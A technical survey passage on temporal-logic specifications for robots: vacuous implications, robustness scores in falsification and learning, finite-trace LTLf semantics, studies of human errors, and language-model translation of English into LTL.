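No car can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, so the consequent is true at the start. The formula should use "and" instead of the implication.

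The tool must also account for how predicates overlap. Speed > 100 implies speed > 80, but a checker that treats them as unrelated propositions would miss any error that depends on the implication. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split the values into separate ranges, such as "above 100" and "above 80 but at most 100", before running the checks.

The evaluation used 87 formulas from a study of a graphical specification tool. The study's participants were twenty people at a university with little or no experience of requirements and ten people from industry who had worked with requirements. Five formulas failed the validity check, nine of the remaining 82 had a redundant conjunct, and five of the last 73 were vacuous. In total, the checks found faults in 19 of the 87 formulas (22%). The other 68 may still have expressed the wrong requirement, since the checks do not compare a formula with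 what its writer intended. Most checks were practical, but one vacuity check took 11 hours.

A sound formula can still be vacuous on a particular recording. To find such recordings, Dokhanchi and colleagues look for the trigger only in the period when it could affect the result. For G[0,5](request → F[0,10] grant), this period is the first 5 seconds. A request at 7 seconds creates no obligation, so the vacuity test must ignore it. For nested operators, their tool adds the windows together. If a second trigger counts for up to 20 seconds after any moment in the first 40, its period is the first 60 seconds.

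They applied this test to simulations of a car's automatic transmission. The runs came from S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for inputs that make a system violate its specification.

| Trigger in the requirement | Runs without the trigger |
|---|---|
| The car shifts from second gear to first | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| The car shifts into first gear | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| Engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 97 of 307 |
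| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 s | 1,996 of 2,000 |

For three of the four requirements, only 21 of 6,000 simulations contained the trigger. An engineer who read "2,000 tests, no violation" would greatly overestimate the evidence.

In words, the last requirement is that the car exceeds 80 within 10 seconds and the engine then stays below 4,500 rpm. Its formula, however, is F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4,500), which puts an implication under "eventually", as in the faulty answer above. Any run in which the car is slower than 80 at some moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies this formula, so even the four runs that contained the trigger may not have tested the engine-speed limit.

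### Searching for violations

Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo simulate a system repeatedly, using robustness to choose each new input and try to push the score below zero. For an implication, the score falls below zero only if the input causes the trigger and the system then responds badly. A search can use its whole budget on inputs that never cause the trigger.

The standard score can also mislead the search when the trigger does occur. In an example from *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019), a request counts when its signal reaches 4, and a grant signal must then reach 4 within two time units. The request signal peaks at 5 and the grant signal at 1. The grant falls short by 3, but the score is max(−1, −3) = −1, which reflects only how far the request exceeded its threshold.

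They therefore ask the engineer to label each signal as an input or an output, and they calculate two numbers. *Output robustness* holds the inputs fixed and measures how far the outputs are from changing the verdict. It is −3 in the example, and +∞ if the inputs alone make the formula true. *Input vacuity* measures how far the inputs could change and still determine the verdict by themselves. It is 0 when the verdict depends on the outputs.

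In a simulation of an engine's air and fuel control, a rule applied when the accelerator pedal moved by more than 10 degrees. One test moved it by 9.95 degrees, narrowly missing the trigger, so the rule required nothing of the controller. The input vacuity of 0.05 and infinite output robustness reflected this, but the standard robustness of 0.08 looked like a narrow pass by the controller.

Ferrère and colleagues then tested how units affect the search. With the pedal angle in degrees, both scores led to the same violation. Changing the unit to full revolutions reduced the threshold from 10 to 0.028. Standard robustness was then 0.028 in all 100 attempts, because this was the margin whenever the pedal was still, whatever the size of the step. With output robustness, the search found a violation after 88 attempts. On a larger fuel-cell model, neither score led to a violation, but output robustness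 was more informative about the system's behaviour.

*Vacuity-aware falsification* first searches for an input that causes the trigger, then varies the rest of the input to make the response fail. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, compared it with ordinary falsification on another version of the engine problem, giving each method 50 attempts of up to 100 simulations.

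| Search method | Ordinary falsification | Vacuity-aware falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 7 of 50 found a violation | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as the search proceeds, benefited far more from the extra guidance than random sampling, which made little use of it. In another experiment, every input was a single pulse that was certain to cause the trigger, and only 4 of 50 attempts found a violation. Reaching the trigger was therefore not the main difficulty in this benchmark, although the experiment does not isolate the value of the trigger because the pulses also limited which inputs the search could try. There is more to gain from finding the trigger first when 99% of runs lack it, as in the transmission tests.

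### Changing the score

A score that is useful for a tester to minimise can be harmful for a learner to maximise. If distance is an input in the obstacle example, the distant robot's output robustness is +∞, so maximising output robustness would reward staying away even more. The division into inputs and outputs is also less clear for a mobile robot, since its distance from an obstacle depends partly on where it drives.

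Several recent methods adjust the score for use in robot control. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot with formulas generated by a language model, applies tanh to each group's robustness. This keeps the value between −1 and 1, so one large margin cannot dominate the total reward. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses only the sign of the robustness. The table shows these scores for the two robots.

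| Score | 10 m away at 3 m/s | 1.5 m away at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 8 | 0.2 |
| tanh of robustness | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Sign of robustness | satisfied | satisfied |
| Output robustness, with distance as an input | +∞ | 0.2 |
| Input vacuity, with distance as an input | 8 | 0 |

Applying tanh to the robustness score limits what the robot can gain by staying away from the antecedent, but it never changes which of two runs scores higher on a single rule. Using only the score's sign removes the extra reward for distance, so runs that satisfy the rule tie. As with a yes-or-no reward, the robot then has a weaker incentive to stay away, but the learner lacks guidance.

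The quadruped method screens its formulas against 50 expert recordings for each type of movement and drops any formula whose median robustness is negative. This removes formulas that are too strict for the experts. But a formula whose trigger never occurred in the recordings would pass, because its robustness would be positive throughout. A designer could add the test for vacuous signals at this stage.

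*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* compares several robustness measures and proposes another, space-left-time robustness. The measures replace the predicate score or the minimum and maximum functions, but they keep ¬a ∨ b as the definition of implication, so a false antecedent still satisfies the implication.

Robust LTL, which has several grades of truth instead of a real-valued score, treats implication differently. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) gives a → b the highest grade if a's grade is no higher than b's, and b's grade otherwise. The implication therefore gets the highest grade when the trigger a is completely false, but also when a occurs and the response b is fully correct, so a robot gains nothing extra by being further from the trigger.

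*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness of the minimum. Once a robot's margin has fallen to 0.2, its score for an "always" rule can never rise above 0.2. Future margins of 0.3 and 5 then give the same score, so a controller that replans as it goes can't use the score to choose between them. The paper's "robustness-to-go" depends only on the remaining trajectory and the part of the formula that still applies, and it improved performance in simulation. This separates the past from the future, whereas the obstacle problem comes from combining the trigger and the response in one number.

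A designer can report the trigger and the response separately by giving the number of encounters within 2 m and the lowest speed margin during those encounters.

### How much signal a formula needs

Time windows also determine how long a trajectory must be. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the horizon of an STL formula as the shortest duration a trajectory must cover for the formula to be fully evaluated. A predicate has a horizon of zero. "And", "or" and "if … then" take the longer horizon of their two parts, and a temporal operator with window [a,b] adds b. The formula G[0,60](spill → F[0,20] clean) therefore has a horizon of 80 seconds, because the robot has until 80 seconds to clean a spill that occurs at 60. The horizon depends only on the formula, so an episode may end before reaching it.

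*Logic-VLA* (2026), a robot policy that takes an STL formula as an input, requires trajectories long enough to evaluate the formula. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos instead cut each window off where the signal ends. Their last transmission requirement has a horizon of 40 seconds, but the simulations lasted 30. If the car reaches 80 at 10 seconds, the engine only has to stay below its limit for the remaining 20 seconds of the simulation, instead of the 30 that the requirement specifies.

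When a recording ends partway through a window, "always" becomes easier to satisfy and "eventually" becomes harder. If a spill appears at 25 seconds in a 30-second recording, F[0,20] clean is false unless the robot cleans within 5 seconds. If the whole window falls after the recording ends, "always" is automatically true and "eventually" is automatically false. An engineer can avoid this by shortening the outer window. The first two transmission requirements cover triggers only up to 27.5 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds to check the response but excludes triggers in the last 2.5 seconds.

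A tool can also report that the result is undecided. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) describes an algorithm that calculates an interval of possible robustness values for a partial signal. Suppose the obstacle rule covers 60 seconds, the robot's top speed is 3 m/s, and its lowest score in the first 30 seconds is 0.2. The final score can't exceed 0.2, and it could fall to −2 if the robot runs into an obstacle at full speed. The interval is therefore [−2, 0.2], so the run has not yet passed or failed.

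During a run, a robot may have to choose an action before the signal is complete. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping* fills in the missing part with a prediction. For each possible action, it simulates what would follow if a recovery controller took over. It then checks the formula on the recorded and predicted parts together, so the result's reliability depends on the prediction's. If the robot must reach a charger within 60 steps, this check can rule out an action that would leave too little time to get there.

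*RTAMT* (2025), a tool for monitoring robustness, supports formulas that refer only to the past, so the monitor can always evaluate them from the recording so far. If a robot must clean within 20 seconds of a spill, such a formula checks whether the robot has cleaned since a spill that occurred 20 seconds ago. The monitor therefore reports a missed cleaning only once the 20 seconds are over. If the recording stops 5 seconds after a spill, the monitor never performs that check.

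## What the temporal operators mean when a trace ends

Unlike STL formulas, LTLf formulas have no time windows from which an engineer can calculate how long a recording must be. The trace can end at any step, and whether the formula is true often depends on the last one. No steps follow it, so the operators are simple to evaluate there.

| Formula | Value at the last step of a finite trace |
|---|---|
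| F p | the same as p |
| G p | the same as p |
| p U q | the same as q |
| X p and X ¬p | false |
| N p and ¬X p | true |

### "Again and again" becomes "at the end"

A designer who wants a robot to keep returning to its charger would write GF charger in LTL, which means that F charger is true at every step. On a finite trace, this formula is true exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last step. The robot must be there because F charger has the same value as charger at the last step. If it is there, F charger is also true at every earlier step, because the last step is still ahead.

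FG charger normally means something different, that from some point on the robot stays at the charger. On a finite trace, if G charger is true at some step, the robot is at the charger from that step through the last step. Conversely, if the robot is at the charger at the last step, G charger is true there. GF p, FG p and "p is true at the last step" are therefore equivalent in LTLf.

Over infinite traces, FG p implies GF p but not the reverse. A robot that charges every ten steps forever satisfies GF charger but not FG charger. In an episode with steps 0 to 199, the same robot visits the charger 20 times, but GF charger is false under LTLf because the last visit is at step 190 and the robot is not at the charger at step 199. A second robot that visits the charger only at step 199 satisfies the formula and would receive the acceptance reward.

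The same change affects the recurring goals in GR(1) specifications. In the doorway example, GF open → GF delivered becomes "if the door is open at the last step, a delivery is happening at the last step". A robot that delivered parcels all day therefore fails if the trace ends with the door open while it is fetching the next one, and a robot that delivered nothing succeeds if the trace ends with the door shut.

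To require repeated visits in a finite episode, the designer has to specify how many. The formula F(charger ∧ F(¬charger ∧ F charger)) requires two visits, with the robot away from the charger in between, and further nesting adds more visits.

### A patrol that no finite run can complete

The collapse of GF leaves a task that the robot can do, although it is the wrong one. Other formulas become impossible. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), give this example:

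F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

If a and b are two rooms, the formula describes a patrol in which the robot visits a at some point, every visit to a is followed by a visit to b, every visit to b is followed by a visit to a, and the robot is never in both rooms at once. Over infinite traces, a robot satisfies the formula if it alternates between the rooms forever.

Suppose a finite trace also satisfied the formula. By the first clause, the robot visits room a at least once, so there is a last visit to a. The second clause requires the robot to be in room b at that step or later, and the fourth rules out the same step, so the robot must visit b later. The third clause then requires another visit to a, which contradicts the assumption that the earlier visit was the last. No finite trace can therefore satisfy all four clauses, however many rounds the robot completes. Without the fourth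 clause, a finite trace could satisfy the formula, but only if a and b were true together at some step.

A planner that follows LTLf correctly, such as the task and motion planner in *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), will find no plan, because no run can reach an accepting state of the formula's automaton. An engineer might then look for a blocked corridor on the map, even though the formula can't be satisfied in any building.

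A program that builds a Büchi automaton and treats its accepting states as final states can accept a run that stops after a complete round, even though the LTLf formula is false on that run. De Giacomo and colleagues found that earlier work on planning had recommended this shortcut.

Deleting the third clause makes the patrol possible again. The robot must then visit b after its last visit to a, but it does not have to return to a. One round satisfies the formula, so a designer who wants more rounds must again write the number into it.

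### Strong and weak next at the last step

Over an infinite trace, every step has exactly one successor, so ¬X p ("it is not the case that p is true next") and X ¬p ("p is false next") are equivalent. On a finite trace they differ at the last step, which has no successor. X p and X ¬p are both false there, so ¬X p is true. The weak next, N, is defined so that ¬X p is equivalent to N ¬p at every step, including the last.

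In LTL, G X p means that p is true at every step after the first. In LTLf, it is unsatisfiable, because X p is false at the last step of every trace, whatever p is. Even G X true ("there is always another step") is unsatisfiable. In LTLf, G N p has the LTL meaning of G X p, and a trace with only one step satisfies it vacuously.

With the wrong "next", a formula can also stop a particular action from coming last. Suppose a robot's arm must not move in the step right after it releases a parcel:

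G(release → X ¬arm_moves)

If the robot's final action is to release the parcel, the antecedent is true at the last step and the consequent is false, so the run fails. The arm did not move, but the formula requires a next step in which it stays still. Deliveries naturally end with releasing the parcel, so the formula rejects normal runs. A planner might add a harmless idle step at the end, or report that no plan exists if it has no idle action. Replacing X with N removes the problem.

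De Giacomo and colleagues found this error in DECLARE, the rule language from process mining. One of its standard patterns, "negation chain succession", is supposed to state that task b never comes immediately after task a. The formula used a strong next, so it also stopped a from being the last task in a process, which none of the informal descriptions of the pattern had foreseen. (They print the pattern with an equivalence, G(a ↔ X ¬b). Their example and their correction work only with an implication, since the equivalence would also require b after every earlier step without a.)

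Weak next (N) can also give the wrong verdict. If a warning arrives at the last step, G(warning → N stopped) doesn't require the robot to respond to it, while the version with strong next (X) counts the run as a failure even though the robot had no time to stop. Which verdict is fairer depends on why the trace ended there.

The choice between weak and strong next also matters when repairing GF charger. A designer might require the robot never to go more than 20 steps without charging, by stating at every step that the robot is at the charger now, at the next step, or at some later step up to 20 ahead. With the weak next, every stretch of 21 steps within the trace must contain a visit, but shorter stretches at the end need not. With the strong next, every option that refers to a later step is false at the last step, so the robot must again finish at the charger.

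Copying formulas between papers is risky because they write the next operators differently. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses X for the strong next and N for the weak one, while *Time to Reason* (2026) uses X for the strong next and X with a subscript w for the weak one. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), a plain X is the weak next and X! is the strong one, so G X p is satisfiable in that paper's notation but unsatisfiable in the other two. *LeanLTL* marks both operators with a superscript, s or w, so readers don't have to guess which one is meant.

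### Formulas that keep their meaning

Many common robot tasks do not have these problems. Once a robot reaches its goal, F goal stays true whatever happens next. Ordered visits such as F(a ∧ F b) also stay true once satisfied, as does ¬b U a, "do not enter b before visiting a". If a robot avoids collisions until the trace ends and nothing happens afterward, G ¬collision is true over the infinite continuation too. In each case, the finite trace gets the same verdict as its infinite extension in which no proposition is true after the end.

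De Giacomo and colleagues call such formulas insensitive to infiniteness and give an automatic test for them. Of the 18 DECLARE patterns they tested, only negation chain succession failed. The response rule G(a → F b) passed, so the delivery robot's cleaning clause, which has the same form, passes too. The clause is still false if a spill happens at the last step, and passing the test only means that it would also be false if the trace continued with no cleaning.

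For some tasks, the end of the trace can serve as a deadline. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues imagine a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. The LTL version needs another proposition, "melted", and three more clauses stating that the ice cream starts unmelted, eventually melts and then stays melted. The clause about eating must also exclude the time after melting. A designer could treat the end of a robot's shift the same way, provided that the trace ends then.

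### How often people make mistakes

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) traces research on how people misunderstand LTL to a talk about robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, introduced LTL with a tutorial that contained a mistake. The speaker didn't notice it, and neither did most of the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then studied students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what a designer does when writing a robot's task.

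The 2024 study extended this work to finite traces. It collected 3,139 responses in five surveys. Two surveys went to students at a British university who had just had lectures on LTL and LTLf. A third went to attendees of a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in AI, and possibly some of their colleagues. The last two went to students in an American course on embedded systems, who were new to temporal logic and answered questions only about LTL. Most questions concerned a panel with three coloured lights. The table shows the percentage of wrong responses.

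| Task | UK students, 2023 | UK students, 2024 | LTLf symposium | Beginners, first survey | Beginners, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Explain why a trace fails | 20% | 4% | 22% | not asked | not asked |
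| Decide whether an equation is valid | 7% | 7% | 21% | not asked | not asked |

About a third of the formulas written by the symposium group were wrong, although eleven of the respondents claimed to know LTLf specifically. This shows that experience with temporal logic is not enough to make a quickly written formula reliable, even when it describes just three lights. It does not show that experts know less than students, because the surveys contained different numbers of questions, the symposium survey did not explain LTLf, and the organisers allowed only 15 minutes for it, although many people finished later.

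Some of these mistakes were not about how traces end. The writing questions asked for both an LTL and an LTLf formula, and many answers were wrong in both. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red) or made the same mistake in another form. This formula requires red to stay off after some red step but allows any number of red steps before it. Under LTLf, it also wrongly excludes a trace in which red comes on only at the last step. Across the three groups that answered questions about finite traces, errors specific to trace length or the final state account for about a fifth of the wrong answers in the first three rows of the table.

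The length errors resemble the problems with "next" described above. Greenman and colleagues asked for a description of red ∧ ¬X blue, and four people answered that the second state must not be blue. A trace with a single red state also satisfies the formula, so no second state has to exist. In another question, the formula was

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

The formula requires each red state to be followed by another red state two steps later, so no finite trace with a red state can satisfy it, for the same reason that no finite trace satisfies the two-room patrol. Seven responses missed this and resembled one that said a trace needs at least three states. A trace without red does satisfy the formula. On finite traces, then, the formula is true only through antecedent failure, and a robot given this rule for its dock could comply only by never docking.

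People also made mistakes with weak next (N). To describe a light that is on in the first state, off in the second and then alternates, nine people wrote a formula with N that is satisfied by a trace consisting of a single "on" state. The same formula with X in place of N is correct in LTL.

When asked for an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", six students wrote FG green. This error comes from the meaning of FG on finite traces. In LTLf, FG green is true exactly when green is on in the final state. LTL traces are infinite and have no final state, so the right answer was that LTL cannot express the requirement. Nobody in the symposium group made this mistake.

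The surveys also included direct questions about whether two equations are valid in LTLf. GF a = FG a is valid in LTLf but not in LTL, while ¬X a = X ¬a is valid in LTL but not in LTLf. The paper reports only the combined error rate for all the equations, so it doesn't show how many people know that GF a and FG a are equivalent in LTLf. Teams can test their own engineers with the surveys published in *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024).

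### Checking what a formula allows

An engineer who reviews a robot's specification has to decide whether every run that satisfies the formula does the task, which is harder than deciding whether one trace satisfies it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this, including 13 who were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag and an STL formula for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the formula.

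Participants answered an average of 45% of the 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but people with that background were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Many participants preferred a version with English words in place of the symbols, but they did no better with it than with the original formulas, so unfamiliar notation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

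Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the opposite was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Someone who reads GF charger this way would picture a robot that charges regularly and approve the formula. To find the fault, the reader has to look for a run that satisfies the formula without doing the task, such as one where the robot visits the charger only once, at the end.

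The experiment weakens the common claim that people can validate a robot's behaviour by reading its formula. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but its own writers. The 45% is not an estimate of how often robotics engineers approve bad formulas, because the experiment did not test vacuity or trace endings and the participants were new to this kind of checking.

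### Formulas written by language models

Designers can now ask a large language model to write the formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 5,900 pairs of English sentences and LTL formulas. They generated the formulas at random, used fixed rules to translate them into stiff English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. A model's answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

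Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right without examples in the prompt and 69% with them. GPT-5.5 got 63% and 67%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 45% and 47%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Random formulas are often stranger than anything a roboticist would write, which may make the benchmark harder than ordinary use. But Bayat and colleagues manually reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed and rewrote many of them, which raised the average scores by about ten percentage points. Because they reviewed only those paraphrases, their changes could hardly have lowered the scores.

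Performance was worse on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where Claude Opus 4.7 got 48% right. For these instructions, the model has to work out which proposition each phrase refers to as well as the logical structure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also found that this made translation harder. The later stages of Bayat and colleagues' system were far more reliable. For 97% of the correctly translated requirements that the synthesis software supported, it found a controller that could satisfy the formula from at least some starting states, and all these controllers did satisfy their formulas. Most of the risk in this system therefore comes from translation.

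Other studies show how a translated formula can be well formed and still wrong, and Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* after this contrast. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models often reversed the "if … then" in one requirement. If a model did this to the cleaning clause and wrote G(F clean → spill), a robot that never cleans would satisfy the formula vacuously. *LTLGuard* (2026), which works with small language models, improved the accuracy of the formulas' meaning most when it both gave the model relevant examples and restricted its output to valid syntax.

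None of these figures measures how well models handle the end of a trace. Bayat and colleagues test equivalence over infinite traces, so their benchmark treats ¬X p and X ¬p as the same answer. It also accepts GF charger as a correct translation of "visit the charger again and again", but if the robot's planner uses LTLf semantics, that formula only requires the robot to finish at the charger. Satisfiability checks have the same limitation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measures whether generated LTL formulas are satisfiable and non-trivial. The two-room patrol and G X p would both pass an LTL check of this kind, although no finite trace satisfies either.

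Bayat and colleagues also translate each generated formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it before synthesis. This check can catch a reversed implication but not a mismatch between LTL and LTLf, because their fixed rules turn G into "always" whichever logic the planner uses. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-text generation with questions that have predefined answers, so that translation can run on a robot with limited computing power. A designer could add a question about whether the task ends.

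Example traces would help users more than another paraphrase. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people sample runs next to a specification, and Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools report which trace lengths a formula accepts. For GF charger, a tool could show one run with 20 visits that ends in the corridor and another with a single visit at the last step, each with its LTLf verdict. For the rule about releasing a parcel, it could show a run that ends with the release, and a user could see that the verdict is wrong without knowing the difference between X and N.

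## Converting formulas between infinite and finite traces

Many tools support only LTL or only LTLf. An engineer whose robot works in episodes may have a model checker that accepts only LTL, while one whose robot patrols forever may want to use the fast synthesis tools for LTLf. Both have to convert either the formula or the run, and some common conversions change the verdict.

### Stopping in a Büchi accepting state

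Planners search for finite plans, but most LTL software produces Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. In 2006, Edelkamp suggested that a planner could use such an automaton unchanged and accept a plan if it ends with the automaton in an accepting state. Gerevini and colleagues repeated the idea in 2009 for PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems. They argued that on a finite run, "visits an accepting state infinitely often" reduces to "ends in an accepting state".

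De Giacomo and colleagues point out that this is wrong in general. Their counterexample is the two-room patrol, which no finite run can complete, so a correct finite automaton for it accepts no trace.

The verdict can also depend on which of the automaton's states are accepting, even when the choice makes no difference in LTL. Consider an automaton for X p with three states. It moves from the first state to the second on any label, moves from the second to the third if p is true, and then stays in the third forever. An LTL tool can mark either the third state or all three as accepting, because every infinite run that doesn't get stuck ends up in the third state. But a run with a single step ends in the second state, so it fails if only the third state is accepting, as with the strong next, and passes if all three are, as with the weak next.

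De Giacomo and colleagues note that an engineer can test the shortcut for a given formula by comparing the result with a correct finite automaton. They also give a direct way to build that automaton, which makes the shortcut unnecessary. Each state of the automaton is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. At each step, the algorithm unfolds F φ into "φ now, or X F φ" and G φ into "φ now, and N G φ". At the last step, anything that begins with X becomes false and anything that begins with N becomes true. An unfulfilled F therefore fails when the trace ends, while a G that has held so far passes. The automaton accepts the trace if no formulas remain to be satisfied.

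Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, use the same automaton construction for infinite and finite traces but check different conditions. For infinite traces, they check whether a run can meet a condition infinitely often, and for finite traces, whether it can end in a state that meets a final condition. Their formulas can also compare a number with its next value, for example to require that a battery's charge always rises. The last step has no next value, so they substitute a default one. They call this choice arbitrary and advise writing "if there is a next step" in front of such comparisons.

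### Adding an "end" symbol

Another approach keeps the LTL tool and extends the finite trace to an infinite one. In 2006, van der Aalst and Pesic added an invisible "end" activity to their process models and required it to occur eventually and then repeat forever. Their models allow only one activity at a time, so every other proposition is false after the original finite trace ends. They then treated the original formulas as ordinary LTL.

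De Giacomo and colleagues found that this works for many formulas but not for all, and they give a translation that always works. It adds a new proposition, "end", and three conditions:

- F end
- G(end → X end)
- G(end → every other proposition is false)

An infinite trace meets these conditions exactly when it consists of a finite trace followed by {end} forever. The formula itself goes through a translation f, which works from the outside in:

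| LTLf formula | Translation into LTL |
|---|---|
| a (a proposition) | a |
| ¬φ | ¬f(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | f(φ) ∧ f(ψ) |
| X φ | X(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) |
| N φ | X(f(φ) ∨ end) |
| F φ | F(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) |
| G φ | G(f(φ) ∨ end) |
| φ U ψ | f(φ) U (f(ψ) ∧ ¬end) |

The "¬end" terms prevent events after the end of the trace from fulfilling a formula's requirement that something happen, and the "∨ end" terms remove requirements on those later steps. A finite trace satisfies φ in LTLf exactly when its extension satisfies f(φ) in LTL.

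Formulas that are insensitive to infiniteness don't need the translation, because they already have the same truth value on a finite trace and its infinite extension. G docked is sensitive. If a robot stays docked for a whole episode, the formula is true in LTLf but false on the extension, because "docked" becomes false after the end. F ¬docked is also sensitive, because it is true on every extension, even if the robot never left its dock.

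An engineer can test any formula for this property with an ordinary LTL tool. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that φ is insensitive to infiniteness exactly when the following formula is true on every infinite trace:

(the three conditions on "end") → (φ ↔ f(φ))

If the test fails, the tool can return a trace on which φ and f(φ) differ in truth value. For example, the formula G(release → X ¬arm_moves) says that an arm must not move in the step immediately after it releases a parcel. One such trace for this formula is {release} followed by {end} forever. The original formula is true on this trace because the arm doesn't move after the end. The translated formula is false because it requires another step before the end.

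When De Giacomo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to run this test on the DECLARE patterns, only negation chain succession failed, whether or not they assumed that exactly one task happens at each step. They also prove that any combination of insensitive formulas using "and", "or" and "not" is also insensitive. Each of the delivery formula's three clauses is insensitive, so the whole formula is too.

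Most of PDDL 3.0's constraints on plans are insensitive too, provided that each condition in them requires at least one proposition to be true. "Sometime docked" meets this requirement, but "sometime not docked" does not. The exception is "always", which fails for the same reason as G docked. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that the large number of insensitive formulas may explain why researchers confused the two logics for so long without noticing.

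In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) study insensitivity for formulas that can also refer to all objects of some type, such as "the robot eventually delivers every parcel it picks up". They also look for conditions under which formulas equivalent on one kind of trace are equivalent on the other. Software that simplifies formulas needs such conditions, because a rewriting rule correct for LTL can change the meaning of an LTLf formula.

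### Repeating the last state

Planners more often extend a finite trace by repeating its last state forever. Bauer and Haslum trace this practice to work by Bacchus and Kabanza in the 1990s in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. It fits the usual planning assumption that only the plan's actions change the world, so nothing changes after the plan ends.

Bauer and Haslum prove that this reading agrees with LTLf on every formula without a "next" operator, so GF charger still only requires the robot to finish at the charger. But this reading has an advantage over LTLf when software rewrites formulas. The extended trace is an ordinary infinite trace, so formulas that are equivalent in LTL remain equivalent. For example, the software can replace ¬X p with X ¬p, which would be a mistake in LTLf.

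Some formulas become equivalent only because the last state repeats. FG(a ∨ b) requires the robot to stay within rooms a and b from some point on, while FG a ∨ FG b requires it to settle in one of them. In LTL, a robot that moves back and forth between the two rooms forever satisfies only the first formula. When the last state repeats, the robot stays where it stopped, so it satisfies either both formulas or neither.

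Before planning, a designer can check whether any finite plan could satisfy a goal under this reading. Bauer and Haslum add a clause to the formula stating that, from some point on, no proposition changes value, and then run an ordinary LTL satisfiability test. The test takes polynomial space and depends only on the goal formula. It would reject GF a ∧ GF ¬a, which requires the robot to keep entering and leaving room a forever.

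Repeating the last state can give the wrong result when a proposition describes an event. Suppose a robot must never beep twice in a row, written G(beep → X ¬beep), and its last action is a beep. Repeating that state makes the robot beep forever, so the formula is false, whereas the "end" extension makes it true. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend repeated states for propositions that describe the world, such as "docked", and the "end" symbol for propositions that describe actions. Robot formulas often contain both kinds of proposition, and then neither extension describes what happens after the run.

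The table compares the three readings at the last step of a run where p and a are true and b is false. The "end" column uses the formulas without the translation f.

| Formula | LTLf | "End" extension | Repeated last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | true | true | true |
| G p | true | false | true |
| GF p | true | false | true |
| X p | false | false | true |
| X ¬p | false | true | false |
| G(a → F b) | false | false | false |

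Any two of the three columns differ in at least one row, but all three match on F p and on the response rule in the last row. Applying f before the "end" extension makes the "end" column identical to the LTLf column.

### Leaving the verdict open

Suppose the delivery robot has delivered its parcel and has just detected a spill when an operator switches it off. The trace is ∅, {delivered}, {spill}. All three readings above make the delivery formula false, although the robot might have cleaned the spill a minute later. An evaluator may prefer a verdict that distinguishes a broken rule from unfinished work.

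Eisner, Fisman and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a formula can have several readings on a truncated path, which is a run that stopped before its natural end. In the weak reading, every proposition counts as true after the cut, so any requirement still unresolved at that point counts as met. In the strong reading, every proposition counts as false there. Negation switches between the two readings, so ¬collision also counts as true after the cut in the weak reading. Their neutral reading corresponds to LTLf.

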